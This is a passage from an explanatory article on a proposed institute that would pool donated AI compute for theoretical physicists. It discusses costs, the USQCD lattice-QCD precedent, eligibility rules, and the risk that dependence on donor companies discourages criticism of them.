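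### What a shared allocation could offer

Pooling access through an institute is a reasonable response to these fears. A theorist with guaranteed compute has less to lose from discussing an idea openly, because the labs can no longer develop it so much faster than the theorist can. An institute could also negotiate terms that no individual would get, such as a guarantee that a lab's staff won't read institute members' work. With models from several companies, physicists could use one model to check another's argument, which is useful when a proof runs to a thousand pages.

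The amounts that Woit heard about are large for theoretical physics. At list price, a year of ChatGPT Plus costs $240, or $36 million for all 150,000 people in OpenAI's November round. Suppose, for illustration, that AIFS got $20 million worth of compute and shared it among 100 physicists in its first year. Each would have $200,000 worth, more than 800 times the price of a year of Plus. At the price of Raju's test problems, that would pay for over 66,000 calculations that each take an expert a day. Nobody has that many well-posed questions, so most of the compute would presumably go to long attempts at open problems, where ordinary subscriptions are weakest.

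Physicists already know how to share an expensive resource. In the United States, those who simulate QCD on lattices pool much of their computing through a collaboration called USQCD. Members submit proposals, and a scientific committee divides up the time. Members are generally expected to share the gauge field configurations they generate, so one group's allocation benefits the others. USQCD also concentrates on American researchers, so the restriction Woit heard about has some precedent. But the US government pays for most of USQCD's computing, which makes a national limit easier to justify than for compute donated by companies that sell their models worldwide. A US-only rule would exclude Raju, who works on quantum gravity and built the test that shows how good the models are.

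Unlike the government, AI companies now compete with lattice physicists by announcing physics results of their own. The theorists best able to judge those announcements may soon depend on the same companies for compute. A physicist who expects a $200,000 allocation to be renewed might hesitate to call a donor's claim misleading, as Woit called OpenAI's. An institute could reduce this pressure by getting compute from several companies and insisting on multi-year commitments that a company can't withdraw after criticism.

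AIFS also faces a problem similar to the committee's when it applied its own policy. The physicists who use the Virtual Lab should not be the only ones deciding who else gets in. AIFS could publish its criteria, let outsiders judge the applications and report who received how much.

Woit's account gives no date for the wider rollout, so it is unclear how large an advantage the pilot's members would gain. The advantage would be small if the pilot lasted three months, while members were still working out how to run the system. But a two-year pilot would cover several generations of models, and members could work through many of the problems the new tools had made tractable before other theorists were admitted.
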